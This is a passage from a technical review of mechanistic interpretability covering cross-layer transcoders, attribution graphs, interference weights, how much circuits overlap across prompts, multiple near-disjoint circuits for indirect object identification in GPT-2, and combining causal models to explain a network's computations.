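| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The last two columns show their proposed improvements. The first computes a latent's weights at all layers from a shared set of factors instead of giving each layer independent weights. The second also hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training, which forces latents to draw on several layers. Masking roughly doubled the number of layers that latents depended on but lowered the scores in all four models, so greater dependence on several layers does not explain the improvement over ordinary crosscoders. All these results come from single training runs.

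### Skipped steps

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use to trace how a model responds to a prompt, each latent takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗfₖ, for k ≤ l

Here fₖ contains the values of the latents at layer k, and Dₖₗ contains their directions for layer l's MLP output. One latent can then represent a feature that persists for ten layers, instead of a chain of ten latents. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model.

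*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that has four inputs, each 1 or −1. The network determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer computes

max(0, a − b − 1), max(0, b − a − 1), max(0, c − d − 1), max(0, d − c − 1)

and its second layer adds these numbers, subtracts 1 and sets a negative result to zero. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without ever activating a second-layer latent. Its first-layer latents recognised particular combinations of inputs and supplied the final answer directly.

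The penalty favors this shortcut because it depends on the length of a latent's output vectors joined into one. Suppose a latent with value 1 adds a vector of length 1 to one layer. Adding another vector of length 1 to a later layer raises the joined length from 1 to √2, or about 1.41, whereas using a separate latent for the later layer would bring the total to 2. The crosscoder loss adds the lengths layer by layer, which removes this advantage. But one commenter who tried the same change on transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were distributed over the layers.

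Larger models show signs of the same shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

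*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active latents and lets the layers compete for them. It reconstructs MLP outputs better than earlier methods, even with 20% fewer active latents than a JumpReLU transcoder. But a latent counts only once toward the limit, no matter how many layers it contributes to, so skipping a step still uses one fewer latent.

Another commenter suggested looking for skipped steps with inputs outside the training set. Suppose the transcoder recognises a = c = 1, b = d = −1 with a latent whose value is

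max(0, a − b + c − d − 3)

and has similar latents for the other three combinations that make the answer true. These latents give the right answer on all 16 original inputs. But for a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

Intervening on the network can also reveal the missing step. When the researchers blocked the first layer's influence on the second, the network's computation broke, although the transcoder's circuit showed no such dependence.

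## Do explanations of single prompts add up to an explanation of a behaviour?

Researchers usually find circuits using a single prompt or prompts built from a few templates, so each circuit explains the network's behaviour on only a small range of inputs.

### Finding a circuit

One widely studied behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". To find the circuit for this behaviour, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module). An edge between two nodes means that the later one takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

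Researchers run the network on the prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the relevant information, for example because the names have changed. To test an edge, they send the corrupted value along it and leave the other edges alone. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose corruption changes the output by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

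### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues explain single prompts in finer units. They replace the network's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and adjust the result until it reproduces the original network exactly on the chosen prompt. The direct effects between active latents are then linear. If latent s has the value a_s, its effect on latent t is

A_st = a_s w_st

where w_st adds up all the paths from s to t that do not pass through another latent. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

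The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for their initials, and from there to latents that promote "DAG". Suppressing the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a later group of latents that promotes words starting with "DA", as expected from the graph.

Each adjustment ties the graph to its prompt:

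- **Attention:** The method fixes how much attention each token pays to earlier ones. Suppose s has the value 2 on an earlier token, and a head passes its effect on with a weight of 1.5 times the attention. If the attention is 0.8, the edge is 2.4. On a prompt where the attention is 0.1, the edge is only 0.3.
- **Normalisation:** Before a module reads an activation, the network divides it by a measure of its size. The method treats this divisor as a constant. On a prompt where the divisor is twice as large, the same contribution has half the effect.
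- **Errors:** The transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs imperfectly, so the method adds the missing part for this prompt as a constant, with no explanation of where it comes from.

The graph also omits inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress latents for "can't answer".

The adjusted model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence about other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested the adjusted model by perturbing it and the original in the same way. One layer after the perturbation, the effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

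Holding attention fixed can also hide the main step. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to it. The reason is probably that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Transformer Circuits Thread, July 2025) adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

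Graphs for different prompts share one dictionary, so researchers do not have to match latents between them. But different latents may play the same role on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. They therefore group latents by hand, according to what matters on each prompt. In the acronym example, they group three latents for "digital" because only the initial D matters. A prompt about digital cameras might need a different grouping.

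### Weights that apply to every prompt

Some of the connections between latents do not depend on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separates transcoder circuits into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not. For a direct path through the residual stream, the second part is the virtual weight

V_st = e_t · Σₗ d_sₗ

where e_t contains the encoder weights of latent t, and d_sₗ is the direction that latent s writes at layer l. The sum covers the layers between the two latents. In principle, a table of these weights would describe the direct interactions on all prompts at once.

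Superposition adds spurious weights to this table. In the earlier pentagon of five features, a latent that writes feature 1 and a later latent that reads feature 2 have a virtual weight of 0.31, even if the network has no use for the connection. For features two corners apart, the weight is −0.81. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and suggest that they may be the main obstacle to analysing circuits globally. When they trained two toy networks with different seeds, only the useful weights matched. This test is harder to apply to large models, and a size threshold does not work because useful and interference weights can be equally large.

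One remedy is to give more weight to latents that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over a large set of text. The score is zero for latents that are never active together, and it made the strongest connections of a sample latent much easier to interpret. But it also gives high scores to some tiny virtual weights, and it misses inhibition. If s always silences t, the two are never active together, so the score is zero although the connection matters.

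Another remedy is to restrict the inputs. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these latents made sense. Latents for particular numbers feed latents for combinations of numbers. The latent for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", for example, feeds latents for sums ending in 5. This gives a single account of many prompts, though only for addition.

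Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested how far filtering can go without such a restriction in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters, which expand into 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. To find weights like this, they estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's predictions on average. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

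Even the second filter leaves about 50 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a sample of virtual weights, roughly half improved the predictions at least slightly. By a rough estimate, the most helpful 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still eight million weights. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and suspect that progress requires better units than tokens and transcoder latents.

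Leo Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. This made the circuits easier to interpret but the models less capable. According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that such small circuits can still misrepresent what the model computes.

Filtering by average effect also makes claims about all inputs less reliable. A connection that matters on one prompt in a million has almost no average effect, so the filter removes it. Researchers have proposed interference weights as a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

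### How much do circuits overlap?

We can also compare circuits from different prompts directly. The usual measure is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits found with paraphrased prompts, and finds that circuits are less stable in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits from variants of one task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that circuits for individual prompts overlap substantially when the prompts share a template, but share almost no edges when the templates differ. Because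 there is no limit to the number of templates people can write, the paper suggests that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

These figures need a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, provides several. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlap by only 65–80%, circuits for different grading tasks by 24–49%, and random circuits by 0.7–5%. Rewording the instructions lowered the overlap, and renaming the labels in the prompt lowered it by a further 10–25 percentage points. In the worst case, the overlap was about as low as the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

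Nodes overlap more than edges. At least 45% of the nodes in the grading circuits stayed the same after rewording. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that 73% of one type of attention head are shared between prompts that give examples of a task and prompts that describe it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain how nodes can match when edges do not. They traced which directions in the residual stream make each head attend to a token. On indirect object identification, the same heads responded to different signals depending on the template. GPT-2's circuits grouped by the order of the names, and Pythia 160M's by smaller changes in wording. Across four languages, the models reused heads, but the signals were often specific to one language.

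Shared nodes are weak evidence that two tasks share a computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds cases in Gemma 2 where indirect object identification and Boolean logic have identical circuits at the level of attention heads and MLPs. But circuits for different tasks barely overlap at the level of neurons.

### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits found on different prompts may overlap little because the network computes differently on those prompts, or because several circuits work well on each prompt and the search returned different ones. We can distinguish these explanations by testing each circuit on the other's prompts.

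*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits found on different sets of prompts for the same copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model must predict D. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixed control. The researchers ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. Circuits for rare tokens were larger. Edges found in only one band also helped the model on the other bands, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

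The method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt under one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer under another. In six models where direct tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its selected nodes, including edges the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Under this test, two circuits can seem interchangeable because of edges that belong to neither.

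So local explanations do combine across the frequency bands. But the prompts differed only in how common their tokens were, a much smaller change than a new template.

### Almost separate circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately search for different circuits. They call many of these "sheaves", meaning circuits that perform the task on their own while every other edge carries zero. An ordinary circuit may need the other edges to carry values from a corrupted prompt. This use of "sheaf" has nothing to do with gluing.

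Their method gives each edge e a number l_e and trains these numbers to keep a small set of edges that performs the task, while the rest of the network fails at it. After finding one set R, they search again with an added penalty proportional to

Σ σ(l_e), over the edges e in R

where σ converts l_e into a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The second search therefore avoids the first circuit's edges where it can.

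On indirect object identification in GPT-2, this produced circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Both were right on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits share about twice as many, despite the penalty.

Removing the first circuit from the network leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the 7% of edges that the two circuits share are essential, or other edges in the remaining network disrupt the second circuit.

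When Chen and colleagues repeated the search to obtain 20 circuits, only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy, and 20 random sets of the same size as the circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but the circuits seem to share a small one, and the other 900 or so edges in each seem to add only the last few percentage points of accuracy.

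### Three edges

Within the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found three that reach 86.7% on their own. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. To find out whether the network needs them, the researchers removed them from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
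| All three | 31.2% |

The network still works if any one edge is removed, but fails if any two are. Removing one edge already cuts the path, so the damage from removing a second must involve other routes that use the same edges.

The three edges also matter more when a circuit has to handle both prompt templates than when it handles only one. The templates are ABBA ("Mary and John … John") and BABA ("John and Mary … John"). When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges and searched for a circuit for one template at a time, they found accurate circuits with less than 3.5% of the network's edges. With the same edges excluded, no circuit they found for both templates exceeded 80% accuracy.

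In this case, local circuits of the permitted kind exist, but the search found no joint one. Wang's formal counterexample to gluing did not settle whether this happens in trained transformers. These circuits may be an example, but they don't prove it, because a better search might find a joint circuit. The search result also depends on excluding the three edges, since accurate joint circuits exist when those edges are allowed.

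### Why there might be many circuits

Chen and colleagues propose the "Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis", which says that a task generally has many accurate circuits with little overlap. They support it with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. If the possible sums are divided into small bins and there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin and so have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits per bin, some pair in the same bin must also have little overlap. The small difference in their scores does not change the answer if the correct name leads by a large enough margin.

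The argument is weaker than the experiments. The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The simplified graph in the proof has 156 edges for GPT-2 Small, which gives at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If we record one number per prompt and sort it into only two bins, 156 prompts already produce at least as many bins as circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits share a bin. A finer graph would allow more prompts. Two circuits that share a bin also agree only with each other, and both could be wrong. The proof separately assumes that they stay close to the full model, and it treats the effect of each edge as approximately linear even when a circuit leaves out most of the network.

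The experiments also suggest that a stricter objective can reduce the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.06. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34. Fewer circuits satisfy the stricter objective, although it may also keep edges unrelated to the task.

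### Combining several causal models

If no simple explanation works for every input, we can use several and state where each applies. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) does this for a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

Their explanations are causal models, which specify what the network computes on the way to its answer. One model computes X + Y first and then adds Z, while another keeps X separate until the end. To test the first, they look for a subspace of one layer's activations that stores X + Y. They run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the values in this subspace with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the causal model is right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the subspace stored only X, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Faithfulness is the share of such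 swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

In the first four layers, the network stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. In between, none of the informative models was fully faithful. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different models:

1. For each model, test the swaps between every pair of inputs.
2. Rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold.
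3. Keep the model with the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat.
4. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial model, which says only that the network computes the answer.

The trivial model is always faithful but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report strength, the share of inputs assigned to an informative model. A higher threshold makes the explanations more accurate but usually assigns more inputs to the trivial model. The method extends an idea from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the largest set of inputs on which a single causal model makes no errors.

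For addition, combinations covered more inputs than single models at faithfulness thresholds of 0.9 and above. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Small on 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". When perfect faithfulness was required, single models covered at most about half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, single models covered everything, so combining them didn't increase coverage.

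The score includes only swaps between inputs in the same group, so it does not test how the groups fit together. If 1,000 inputs form two equal groups, half of all possible swaps are between groups and do not affect the score. The algorithm also uses the swap results to form the groups, so some of the coverage could be due to chance.

### Is a list of cases a global account?

A list of cases can be the correct explanation. The transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two cues use one computation for copying and another for recall, so an account that described both as a single mechanism would be wrong. A list can also be equivalent to a single formula. In the earlier example of probes, "plural if s > 0 in statements and if s < 0 in questions" means the same as "plural if st > 0", and it would be odd to accept the formula as a global account but reject the list.

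The objection is that a long enough list can describe anything. A list with one circuit per prompt covers every prompt we have examined but gives no information about the next one. To be useful for new inputs, a list needs a rule that can assign them to a case before we analyse them. The cue provides such a rule. The algorithm of Pîslar and colleagues returns groups of inputs, but someone would still have to find what the members of each group have in common. This matters little when the inputs are three small numbers, because the researchers can test all 1,000 combinations, but nobody can test every possible text.

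The rule should also describe something the network computes. We can test this by taking the internal representation of the cue from one prompt and inserting it into another. If the network switches from copying to recall, the rule is part of its mechanism, and the list with its rule is a global account of the task. If it does not switch, the list may still predict the network's behaviour, but it does not explain how the network switches between the cases.
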